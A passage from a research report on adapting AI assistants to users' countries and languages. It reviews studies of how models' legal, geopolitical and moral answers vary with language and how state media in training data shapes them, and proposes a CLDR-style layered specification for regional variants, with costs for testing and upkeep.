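| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Stating a country in the prompt made the advice more collectivist than switching language did. Once the country was stated, language made almost no difference on average, but its effect varied by model. Using the local language made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist, and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. A developer therefore cannot assume that using the local language will shift advice in a particular direction.

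Ten dilemmas is a small set, the translations came from Google Translate, and the scoring models were given each user's country, which may have influenced their scores. The comparison of languages with the country held constant is the most reliable, because the scoring models had the same information for each language.

The audit's main finding, that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, is not reliable because the audit took most of its local values from the wrong survey questions. For example, it measured attitudes to women's careers with question 75 of the World Values Survey, which is about confidence in universities. The question it used for divorce is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The comparison between language and stated country does not depend on these questions.

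Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of the survey's questions to four models and measured the distance between each model's answers and those of local people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching to the local language moved the answers between 0.034 further away and 0.012 closer. Stating the user's country did slightly better, moving them between 0.007 further away and 0.038 closer. Asking the model to predict how someone from that country would answer worked best in three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, this cut the distance from 0.343 to 0.270.

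The models therefore contain more information about a country's opinions than they use when answering a user from that country. That may be right, since people who mention where they are from have not asked the model to agree with their compatriots.

Language is an even weaker guide where many countries share it. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that switching from English to Arabic reduced the spread of models' answers across Arab countries by 15.7% or 33.5%, depending on how the prompt framed the task. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, none of the four models reproduced the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either language.

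### How much values vary within a country

Even if a model had the exact average for every country, its guesses about individuals would often be wrong, because people in the same country hold different values. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of four cultural values, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Differences between countries accounted for only 16% to 21% of the variance, a measure of how widely people's values are spread, and the rest was within countries.

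Taras and Steel had earlier put the share of variation between countries at 10% to 30%, while Geert Hofstede, whose survey made national culture scores popular, put it at 4.2%. The 2016 analysis may overstate how much country matters because it used sample averages, which hide much of the disagreement between individuals. It also covered mainly work-related values.

Research on broader values suggests the same. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering 67 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity seemed likely to be a value that people within a country share. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* asked people for examples of values in practice, and these also mostly varied more within countries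 than between them. However, *Worldwide divergence of values* found that the average values of 76 countries moved apart over several rounds of the World Values Survey, so a person's country may be becoming more informative about their values.

These shares determine how much a national default reduces error. Suppose the total variance is 1 and *ρ* is the share of it between countries. A system that assumes everyone holds the world's average value has a typical error of 1. Using each country's average instead reduces the error to √(1 − *ρ*).

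Now take a country that is clearly more collectivist than most, one standard deviation above the average country. If values follow a bell curve with the same spread in every country, the share of its residents who are more individualist than the world average is

Φ(−√(*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Share of variance between countries | Reduction in typical error from knowing the country | Residents on the individualist side of the world average |
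|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 2% | 42% |
| 20% | 11% | 31% |
| 30% | 16% | 26% |

At 20%, close to Taras and colleagues' estimate, a collectivist default would match the leaning of 69% of residents and go against the leaning of the other 31%. An individualist default would do the reverse, so the national average is somewhat useful, but it is weak evidence about any one person. It might justify mentioning family duty earlier in the answer to the user with the widowed father, but not telling that user to give up the job.

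Occupation is sometimes a better guide than country. Taras and colleagues found that seven occupational groups accounted for about half the variance in people's acceptance of unequal power. Most people would find it insulting if a model gave clerks and managers different advice about obeying the boss, yet the evidence for varying that advice by country is weaker.

A country's tax rules apply to its residents whatever they value, so country is a much better guide to legal context a user has left out than to how that user would make a value trade-off. Country can still be too broad a guide. Tenancy law in the United States varies by state, and inheritance law in India depends partly on religion.

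### The mistakes each signal makes

A system rarely knows a user's country for certain. It has to work from signals, and each goes wrong for different people.

| Signal | Migrants | Travellers | People in multilingual states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | May get the law of the country they left | Get answers for home when they need local rules | May get a neighbouring country's law, such as France's for a French speaker in Belgium |
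| Current location | Usually get the right law, but perhaps the wrong language or customs | Get the right emergency number but the wrong tax rules | Get the right country, but perhaps the wrong language |
| Country the user states | May get the wrong law if they name their country of origin | Get the right answer if they say which country the question concerns | Get the right national law, but not regional rules |
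| Account setting | Get outdated answers if they forget to change it after moving | Get the right answers about home but the wrong ones about where they are | Get good answers if language and region are separate settings |

The Polish nurse shows how these errors arise. A model that went by language might explain Polish tenancy law. A model that went by location would correctly choose Norwegian law, unless the nurse asked about the deposit while visiting family in Kraków. Adding "I am from Poland" would be truthful but would mislead the model further. Jeripity Venkata found that sentences of this form changed the advice more than language did. But in ordinary English they can refer to where someone grew up or where they live now, and for a migrant those are different countries.

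An account setting is useful because the user can see and correct it. Software locales already record language and region separately, so a nurse in Norway could choose Polish text and Norwegian rules. But a school or employer may control the account, and many people never open the settings page.

The best signal also depends on the question. A tourist in Lisbon with chest pain needs the Portuguese emergency number, whatever country is listed on their account. If the same tourist asks about a tax return while still in Lisbon, they probably need their home country's rules.

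### When to ask and when to assume

A system can keep clarifying questions to a minimum by asking mainly when its signals conflict. If the user's language, location and account setting all point to Norway, a question about rent will rarely need clarifying. If the question is in Polish and the account still lists Poland, but the phone is in Oslo, the system has good reason to ask where the flat is.

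The stakes matter as well. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* is the harm a wrong guess would do, and *c* is the trouble of answering the question. Suppose a system is 95% sure of the country, and the wrong tenancy law would waste an hour of the user's time. The expected loss is three minutes, far more than the few seconds it takes to name a country. With a date format, the user would probably notice the mistake at once and could fix it in seconds, so the system should just guess.

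Stating the assumption is even easier. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model name the country at the start if it answers for one country before it knows the user's location. The nurse can read "If your flat is in Norway" in a second and correct a wrong guess. They also suggest a brief comparison of several countries, though a long one would be hard to read. They have not tested any of these methods on users, so it is unclear how many people would notice the warning or find it helpful.

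Stating the assumption works less well for values. "Assuming that you put family first" would sound presumptuous, and many people could not say in advance how much duty matters to them. The model would do better to ask about circumstances, such as whether a sibling lives near the widowed father, and then explain the choices.

Saving users' answers would spare them from repeating themselves. A saved country of residence may stay correct for years, but someone who chose a career over a parent in one conversation may not want the model to assume the same choice in every later one.

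## Whether a model's facts and judgements already change with language

Language is a poor guide to what a user needs, but it already changes how models answer. Some of this variation is appropriate. Advice about a rental deposit should differ between Norway and Poland because their laws differ, but an account of who governs Crimea should be the same for Russian and Ukrainian speakers. Kazeev and Phan's floor and OpenAI's localization policy both depend on this distinction, since they let tone vary but not facts.

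A developer can follow such a rule only if its models can change their tone without changing the facts. The developer also needs to know how the shared model's behavior differs between languages before anyone localizes it, because every regional variant will start with those differences.

### Asking in several languages who owns a territory

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, introduced a way to measure whether a model's answers change with language. Their dataset, BorderLines, covers 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list, with 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to. They asked a model each question in English and in the main language of each claimant, then compared the answers.

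Ceuta illustrates the method. Spain governs this city on the North African coast, and Morocco claims it. The model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. Wikipedia, which serves as the answer key, lists Spain.

| Measure | What it compares | Score for Ceuta, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The English answer with the key | 100 |
| Controller's language (*C*) | The Spanish answer with the key | 100 |
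| Other claimants' languages (*N*) | The Arabic answer with the key | 0 |
| Consistency | Each pair of answers | 33, because one pair in three agrees |

The bias score is the relative gap between *C* and *N*:

bias = 100 × (*C* − *N*) / *N*

For Ceuta alone this would require dividing by zero, so the researchers first average *C* and *N* over many territories. A model that gave the same answer in every language would have a bias of zero. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, averaged 76.9 in the controllers' languages and 63.2 in the others, which gives a bias of about 22.

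On Crimea, GPT-4 chose Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. But it added a note about Ukraine's international recognition to the first answer and one about the illegality of the annexation to the second. The researchers had told it always to pick one country, and an open question might have produced much more similar accounts.

They also told GPT-4 to answer "as a UN peacekeeper". This cut the bias score to 10.2 and changed both answers about Crimea to "Ukraine". However, it created a new contradiction over the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian. GPT-4 had previously answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it answered "Syria" in Arabic. Its answers about Taiwan also began to differ between simplified characters, which the mainland uses, and traditional characters, which Taiwan uses. A developer who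 looked only at the average score would have missed both problems.

A good score on BorderLines doesn't prove that a model is neutral. Its answer key records who controls each territory, so a model that always named whoever controlled the land would score very well, while an answer based on legal title would be marked wrong wherever title and control differ.

### What newer models do

The GPT-4 in that study dates from March 2023, but the answers of much newer models still vary with language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten favouring each side. Agreement with the Russian side minus agreement with the Ukrainian side gives a balance between −100 and 100.

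The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. It was weakest, at −27.3, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have reached the models' training text. But the models have probably seen little Sango, and poor comprehension of the statements might also bring ratings nearer the middle. The translations had only automatic checks, so the results for small languages are harder to trust.

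Models also tend to agree with whatever statement they receive, which can look like bias. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by testing each statement and its reverse. For example, they tested the claim that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and also the opposite claim. If a model agrees with both, it scores +1 and −1 on the same political scale, which average to zero. If it has a real leaning, it agrees with one and rejects the other, so the two scores have the same sign and do not cancel out.

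After the correction, Mistral's model was neutral, even though it had agreed with statements more readily than any other. Alibaba's Qwen, whose answers depended just as much on the wording, clearly leaned towards China.

All 11 models, including the five American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English. The average shift was 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2. Portuguese, which is neither side's language, moved the answers by only 0.12, so using a foreign language explains little of the shift.

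Models do not always favour a country when asked in its language. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on disputes between Korea, China and Japan. Questions in Korean often produced answers that favoured Korea, but questions in Japanese rarely produced answers that favoured Japan. A developer therefore cannot tell from the language alone which country a model will favour, and has to test each language.

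Most of the newer evidence concerns judgements, such as whether NATO bears substantial responsibility for the war. It is good evidence that opinion and emphasis change with language, but weaker evidence that recent models make plain factual errors in some languages, for example about who holds a city or when an army entered it.

### Variation that nobody chose

Much of this variation probably comes from training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese training text for passages that matched news written or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

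They then tested whether such text could change a model. They gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country, while a copy trained on the same number of ordinary Chinese web pages still called it autocratic.

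The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it makes state media a likely cause, even if nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended the effect.

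State media can have even more influence in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in one large training collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but well under 1% of the English ones. Some state outlets are editorially independent, such as the public broadcasters that supply between 6% and 7% of the pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic. But in Uyghur and Belarusian, governments control the outlets that supply most of the state-media pages.

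Chatbots that look up documents before answering can also pick up a government's view from those documents. The same researchers let four older models consult state media while answering the BorderLines questions. Their answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they read, most strongly when they read its English-language articles for foreigners. With access to every claimant's media, the models answered more consistently across languages but tended to agree less often with Wikipedia.

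A company could make answers consistent by translating every question into English before passing it to the model. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove the visible inconsistency but leave the influence in place. It would also give everyone answers with the slant of the English text.

### Moral judgements that move with language

If a model's moral judgements changed with language as the judgements of people who speak that language do, that might be a useful kind of localization. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers translated three sets of moral questions, two from English sources and one from a Chinese source, into the other languages. A fourth set contained dilemmas written in each language, with judgements from speakers of that language.

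On the questions from English sources, the models' verdicts in English differed from their verdicts in Spanish 18% of the time, in Russian 20% and in Chinese 21%.

The changes did not bring the models reliably closer to local opinion. On dilemmas written in each language, the models' answers matched those of its speakers best in English, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Each language had its own set of dilemmas, so some may have been harder than others, but a model that had learned Hindi speakers' moral views should have scored higher than 0.32.

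One example looks more like a misunderstanding than a cultural difference. Someone stops exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking. A model accepted this explanation as reasonable in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, but rejected it in Arabic on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively. Nothing in that reasoning seems distinctively Arab. Larger versions of Qwen also improved most in Arabic and Hindi, which suggests part of the problem is weak command of the language.

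Farid and colleagues found some partial matches. The best model reasoned mainly about consequences in five languages but put more weight on duty in Hindi, which fits earlier research on South Asian values. However, they found few connections between the models' choices and speakers' own moral values. Concern for others' suffering did not significantly predict the choices in any language, and none of the measured values did so in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. They had only 194 dilemmas per language, so they could have missed weak connections.

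*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for ten Chinese and ten American models. The researchers gave the models a questionnaire on moral values and survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, their similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the researchers used answers given in Chinese for the comparison with Chinese people. Using the language of the people being compared raised similarity by only about 0.04.

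Asking a question in Mandarin can therefore make a model more favourable to the Chinese government without bringing its view of divorce much closer to that of people in China. State media may explain the difference, because it constantly covers China's leaders and institutions and probably covers private morality less. If so, Chinese users would get answers closer to their government's politics but not much closer to their neighbours' values, which is nearly the opposite of what most supporters of localization want.

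### Where tone ends and substance begins

Even a developer that controlled all this variation would have to decide which differences to allow. The order of names is a fairly easy case. CLDR lets each language put its own customary name for the Falklands first, and a model could do the same in a sentence about the islands. As long as the sentence mentions both claimants, a reader learns the same facts in either order. The order matters more in a spoken reply, because a listener may stop paying attention after the first claim.

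A model that switched verbs by region could give different accounts of the same event. In the coverage of Crimea that Li, Haider and colleagues collected, a Russian outlet wrote in English that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Both report the 2014 change of control, but "rejoined" suggests a willing return and "annexed" suggests a seizure.

The choice between "administered by" and "occupied by" is harder because a careful writer could defend either. Israel administers the Golan Heights in the sense that its officials run the area. Calling the area occupied adds the legal claim that Israel does not have rightful title to it. Most governments accept that claim, but Israel rejects it, as has the United States since 2019. If a model wrote "occupied" for users in Syria and "administered" for users in Israel, each version could pass as a choice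 of wording, but only the Syrian users would learn that Israel's title is in doubt. A model can avoid the problem by stating separately who controls the land and who recognizes that control.

Omissions are the hardest to judge. In Russian- and Ukrainian-language state media, Russian outlets supplied 96% of the facts about the bridge that Russia built to Crimea, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of the facts about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. A model that relied on Russian coverage could describe the bridge accurately and never mention the Tatars. OpenAI's rule on the "balance of facts" should still forbid that answer. But every short answer leaves out most of the facts, so the rule needs a way to tell harmful omissions from ordinary ones.

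Two versions can reasonably be said to differ only in tone if they lead readers to the same answers about who controls a place, who claims it and what happened there. The substance has changed if readers of one version would get an important answer wrong or could not answer at all.

### Whether anyone can measure balance

Comparing two answers is much easier than showing that either is balanced. On Chupilkin's scale, a score of zero means equal agreement with both sides, but one of the statements is that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO. Agreeing equally with that statement and its pro-Ukrainian counterpart would not obviously be fair. Chupilkin therefore labels the statements by the side they favour, not by whether they are true.

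The scoring used by Guey and colleagues has a different problem, because it gives zero both to a careful answer that takes no side and to a refusal. A user therefore learns very little from the finding that ByteDance's model took no position in 57.7% of its answers. The test language also matters. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models in three languages and concluded that testing only in English gives incomplete evidence about how a multilingual model behaves.

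A test for changes in substance can avoid some of these problems because nobody has to define perfect balance. Suppose a developer adapts its model for a country with a disputed border. Before seeing any answers, historians from both sides could list the facts a fair account should contain and note which side each fact helps. Testers would then ask the shared model and the local version the same open question 100 times each, using the same language for both so that language could not explain a difference.

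Reviewers who did not know which version had produced an answer would mark each fact as present, missing or contradicted, and answer questions such as "Does this describe the territory as part of our country?" Waight and colleagues have shown that blind comparison can work. They put answers from Chinese and English prompts into the same language and asked nine assistants which was more favourable to China's government. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time on questions unrelated to China. A test of a local version needs similar control questions to check whether reviewers are reacting to its style.

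Suppose that facts helpful to the government appear in 90 of 100 answers from each version, while a massacre by its army appears in 90 answers from the shared model and 60 from the local one. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 41, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Shorter answers are also an unlikely explanation, because they would normally omit facts helpful to the government too. With 40 facts on the list, about two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the versions did not differ, so testers should repeat any worrying result with fresh answers.

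Such a result would be strong evidence that the local version had changed the substance, even if every sentence in it were true and polite. It would not show that the shared model was right, because that model might have learned one side's account from its training text and the local version might have corrected it. The historians would then have to judge which account was better.

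## How a regional variant could be specified, tested and maintained

Testers can compare a local version with the shared model only if somebody has written down how the two should differ. A developer that serves many countries also has to keep that record correct for years as laws, place names and the model change. CLDR's maintainers have maintained such a record for software conventions for about two decades, and much of their method is in how they arrange the data.

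### How CLDR keeps its data manageable

CLDR stores its values in data files, separate from the programs that use them. Unicode advises software makers to store information in a neutral form, such as an amount and a currency code, and to format it as close to the user as possible. Software can easily write a stored date in Romanian or French, but translating a finished Romanian sentence into French is much harder. Formatting on the user's device also makes it easier to apply that user's settings.

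Locales inherit most of their values from a parent and store only those that differ. The root is at the top, and Unicode keeps it as neutral as it can. To find a value for American English, software checks that locale, then English, then the root. Argentine Spanish inherits from Latin American Spanish. In version 36.1 of the Unicode Consortium's locale data, the file of country names for Argentina had only four entries of its own, including a short form for the United Kingdom. It had none for the Falkland Islands, so Argentina's name for the islands came from a parent.

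A missing entry could mean that somebody checked the parent's value and agreed with it, or that nobody looked. Unicode marks the first case with three upward arrows while it collects data. For example, a Swiss vetter used the arrows to confirm that the German name for the Abkhaz language is also right in Switzerland. Another marker blocks inheritance, for example when a language has no phrase for "two days ago".

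Inheritance can also hide missing data. In version 49, the Unicode Consortium fixed software that had overstated Haitian Creole's coverage level by counting data inherited from another language.

Choosing what software falls back on when a value or language is missing can be sensitive. Before version 46, software following CLDR's matching rules offered Russian to Ukrainian speakers if it had no Ukrainian text and they had not chosen a usable second language. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 46 Release Note* (2024) records the removal of that rule, and these users now get the system's default language. For alphabetical order, Unicode requires missing rules to come from the neutral root instead of the system's default language. Otherwise, a list in Nama, a language of southern Africa, could appear in Swedish order because the computer was set to Swedish. AI developers need a similar rule so that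 a model lacking an Argentine value does not silently use an American one.

Some conventions depend on region more than language, so CLDR stores them separately. It has no file for French in the United States, but software can still combine American dollars with the French way of writing amounts. Users can also override settings by adding a key to the locale's identifier. For example, "en-GB-u-rg-uszzzz" means British English with American regional defaults, such as currency and units. The key "fw" changes only the first day of the week.

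Since version 46, CLDR's alternate forms have also included an "official" label for cases where the official value differs from the customary one. The Unicode Consortium first applied it to a few language names and some of the marks that separate digits.

South African English shows why such a label is useful. Contributors told the Unicode Consortium that most shops and bank statements used a decimal point, but CLDR did not. The Consortium's *SBRS v44* (2023) lists the resulting correction. In a discussion at LibreOffice, a free office suite, one participant was inclined to follow CLDR even if it contradicted official style guides. A shop and a government office might reasonably want different formats, and a database with both lets each choose.

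Coverage levels show how complete a locale's data is. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Coverage Levels*, a new language needs "core" data before it can enter CLDR. The "basic" level adds essentials such as month names, quotation marks and number formats. Software makers can use a published list to leave out every locale below the level they need.

The Unicode Consortium never alters a published version, so even a small correction needs a new version number. Stable data also needs stable identifiers. In 2020 Iran renumbered almost all its provinces, and the code for Yazd became the code for Qom. A setting for Persian as used in Yazd then referred to Qom, although nobody had edited the setting. Unicode's committee learned of this only in late 2025 and planned replacement codes for version 49, but the Consortium still listed the problem as unsolved when that version came out.

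### A small specification for Spanish in Argentina

The invented specification below applies this design to a chatbot; no developer is known to use its format. The global base has a country-neutral entry for every field. The regional layer, for Spanish in Argentina, contains only differences from the base. The user layer contains the choices of one woman who lives in Rosario. Only the base can set locked fields, so a developer would put its floor there. A full system would also have a layer for Spanish in general, as CLDR does.

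If a field is locked, the chatbot uses the base entry. Otherwise it checks the user layer, then the regional layer, then the base, and uses the first entry it finds.

| Field | Global base | Spanish in Argentina | User in Rosario | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | The number for the place where the person is now | None | None | Yes |
| Spanish word for "you" | *tú* | *vos* | None | No |
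| Advice on family care | Ask about circumstances, then set out the options | Same as base, checked | Ask about circumstances, then recommend one option | No |
| Services for older people | Ask which country | PAMI, the public health insurer for pensioners | None | No |
| Danger to life | Always mention it | None | None | Yes |
| Name of the Falkland Islands in Spanish | Islas Malvinas | Same as base, checked. Alternate: Islas Malvinas (Falkland Islands) | Use the alternate | No |
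| Status of a disputed territory | Say who governs it and who claims it | None | None | Yes |

Suppose the user is visiting Lisbon when she writes in Spanish that she has chest pain and asks what number to call. The emergency field is locked, so the chatbot goes straight to the base, which requires the number for her current location. Her phone is in Portugal, and a separate table of countries gives 112. The word for "you" is not locked and she has no entry for it, so the chatbot takes *vos* from the regional layer and replies "Llamá al 112". If the regional layer could set the number, she might have got 107, an Argentine ambulance number, instead. If the chatbot could not tell where she was, it would have to ask, because the table has no default country.

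Back home, she asks the chatbot whether to give up her job and move in with her widowed father, who has started leaving the stove on. The chatbot must mention the stove because the field that requires this is locked. The Argentine maintainers could have put family duty first in the regional layer, but they checked the base default and kept it because a national average is weak evidence about one person. She has asked for a recommendation in her own entry, which outranks the maintainers' entry. The chatbot therefore warns her about the stove, asks whether anyone else could be with her father during the day, suggests asking PAMI about care, and recommends one option once she has answered.

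The table does not determine which option the model recommends. A developer could add a field such as "weight of family duty: 0.6", but nobody would know what 0.6 required in a particular answer. The specification sets the form of the advice and the facts it must include, but the model's training still determines how it balances duty and career. Testers can learn this balance only by collecting many answers.

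Finally, she asks in Spanish who governs the Falkland Islands. The name is not locked, and she has chosen the alternate, so the chatbot writes "Islas Malvinas (Falkland Islands)". The status field is locked, so the answer must say that Britain governs the islands and Argentina claims them. If she asked in English, the chatbot would take the name from the English data but state the same facts. An Argentine ministry that built a product on this chatbot could choose to use the Spanish name alone, but it could not remove either fact.

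### What upkeep costs

With 200 regions and 100 behaviours, a complete table would have 20,000 cells. If 5% of the cells differ from the value they inherit, maintainers would write only 1,000 regional entries, or about five per region, plus the 100 in the base. The 5% is an assumption, and at 20% they would write 4,000 regional entries. CLDR's regional data depends heavily on inheritance. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 48 Release Note* (2025) counts 104 locales at the "modern" level and another 305 regional variants of them, with 46 locales for French alone.

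Inheritance also makes corrections easier. If 10 of 200 regions have their own entry for a behaviour, one change to the base reaches the other 190. Without inheritance, someone would have to make 190 edits and would probably miss a few. A mistake in the base would also reach all 190 regions, so the base deserves more careful review than a regional entry.

Checking the 19,000 inherited cells at five minutes each would still take people who know the regions nearly 1,600 hours. Coverage levels can spread this work out. If 20 of the 100 behaviours were classed as "basic", such as emergency numbers and the law assumed to apply, a developer could check those first in about 330 hours and delay launching a regional variant until its basic fields were complete.

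Testing benefits much less from inheritance. When software inherits a date format, one test of the lookup rule covers every region that uses it. A model needs tests in the inherited cells as well, because an instruction or extra training meant for Argentina could also change its answers in Chile. With 30 answers per cell, a full test would take 600,000 answers. A developer could instead test all 1,000 regional entries and one in 20 of the inherited cells, for a total of 1,950 cells and 58,500 answers. That is practical if software can mark the answers, but not if a person has to read each one.

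### Whether a model follows what is written

A model that reads a description of a country may hardly change what it does, unlike a calendar program that reads "Monday". *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026) tested ways of bringing models closer to a country's values without retraining them. It used dilemmas in which a driverless car must spare one of two groups, such as the young or the old, and compared the models' choices with those of people from 20 countries in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions.

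The table gives the average distance between people's preferences and those of Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. Zero would be a perfect match.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.454 |
| A paragraph describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Changing the model's internal activity | 0.430 |
| A prompt using six personas | 0.364 |
| DISCA, the researchers' own method | 0.346 |

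The paragraph reduced the distance by less than half a percent. DISCA did much better. It runs the model as four imaginary residents, three of different ages and one representing the national average, and combines their choices. It also pulls each decision towards earlier decisions for the same country.

However, much of DISCA's improvement may have little to do with the country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave it the wrong country's profile, the distance rose by no more than 0.003 on a smaller model and by about 0.02 on a larger one. Less extreme choices score better on their measure, and combining several personas probably makes choices less extreme whichever country the personas come from. A developer who saw only the improved score could easily conclude that the model had learned Argentine values.

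*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, June 2026) tested whether models vary their choices between countries in the right direction. Four models were given nine scenarios in which a robot must decide whom to help first. In one, a care robot can calm either one distressed resident with dementia or three. Each scenario had versions set in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, written in the local language. With four kinds of prompt and 100 repetitions, this produced 57,600 decisions.

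Moral Machine data ranks the four countries by how strongly people prefer, for example, to save the larger group. Americans have a much stronger preference for this than Japanese people. For each pair of countries, Ng and Kasneci checked whether the model also favoured the larger group more often in the country with the stronger preference. They summarized the results with

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

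A model that treated every country alike would score 0, and one that always got the order right would score 1. The score over 864 pairs was 0.086, so correct orderings outnumbered incorrect ones by only about 74.

| Prompt | τ |
|---|---|
| The scenario alone | 0.051 |
| Adding the country and that the robot mainly serves local people | 0.051 |
| Also asking for step-by-step reasoning | −0.079 |
| Also adding contrasting examples of local preferences | 0.319 |

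Naming the country made no difference on average, and it made GPT-4o worse. The contrasting examples helped, but they told the model which way people in that country tended to lean, so the improvement shows mainly that models can use a fairly direct hint. Even with the examples, GPT-4o did not improve, and across the models, the share of choices that followed the countries' ranking fell from 46% to 25% when the dilemma was between many people and few.

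These results don't show that models ignore every regional instruction. Both studies used forced choices between strangers, which are very different from advice to a daughter about her father. The models Ng and Kasneci tested are also old. Newer ones may do better, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still understated the differences between societies in Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms.

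Specific rules look more promising than descriptions of a country. In another test by Dao-Sy and colleagues, models judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable. When the prompt already included the relevant value or rule of thumb, the unadapted model did better than the one with DISCA. This supports writing fields such as "ask about circumstances, then set out the options" rather than "Argentines value family". Dao-Sy and colleagues also warn that their method must never infer a person's values from nationality, and that a system should prefer the user's stated preferences when it has them.

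### Prompts, fine-tuning and separate models

A developer can implement a regional layer by adding instructions to the prompt, fine-tuning the shared model for each region, or training a separate model.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, though longer prompts make each request slightly dearer | Local data and a training run for each region, repeated for each new shared model | Highest, especially for a frontier model |
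| Reliability | Better for specific rules than for national values | Can change habits that prompts leave alone, but may also change unrelated behaviour | Depends on the training data, and a local model may be less capable |
| Ease of inspection | Good if the developer publishes the prompt | Poor, because outsiders must infer the changes from answers | Poor, unless the developer documents its data and methods |

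Prompting is the best place to start because a maintainer can read an instruction, correct it and test it the same day. The chatbot also needs only the fields relevant to the current request. An instruction about the Falklands would just lengthen the prompt for a question about rent. However, the model may follow an instruction in one conversation and miss it in the next.

Fine-tuning suits habits that affect every answer, such as the verb forms that go with *vos*. It is a poor way to store facts that change, because correcting one phone number could mean another training run. It is also less precise than the specification. In *PLURAL*, models trained towards national averages lost most of the variation between countries. A developer covering 200 regions would also have to retrain and test 200 models whenever it replaced the shared model.

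A separate model gives a country more independence, but not necessarily a better match with local values. Mistral Large scored 0.315 in Ng and Kasneci's audit, far above the other three models, so the choice of model can matter more than the prompt. Nobody outside Mistral knows enough about its training to explain the difference, which makes it hard to reproduce.

DISCA costs less than retraining but has drawbacks as a product. It runs the model at least five times for each decision and needs the model's score for every possible answer, which many commercial services don't provide. Its decisions for a country also depend on the questions it has already handled for that country, so the same question could get different answers on different days even if nobody had changed anything.

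Ordinary software can handle some fields without relying on the model. It can look up an emergency number, insert it in the reply and check that it is there, and it can do the same for the name used for the Falklands. A sensible developer would handle as many fields as possible this way, use prompts for rules of conduct, and fine-tune mainly for language. Advice would still be the hardest part to control, whatever the method.

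### Keeping a variant correct

Even a tiny change to regional data can break software. CLDR version 42 replaced the ordinary space before "AM" and "PM" in English times with a narrower one that keeps the time on one line. People could not see the difference, but some programs could no longer read the times. OpenJDK's *Loose matching of space separators in the lenient date/time parsing mode* reports that the change broke some Java applications. Mozilla's *Sites affected by the new date-time format change* lists broken websites, including Home Depot's.

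To fix the problem, Mozilla restored the ordinary space in its browser's output, Java began to accept either character, and the Unicode Consortium added alternate English time formats with a plain space. A regional change to a model could have equally unexpected effects, which would be harder to trace because a model produces no error message.
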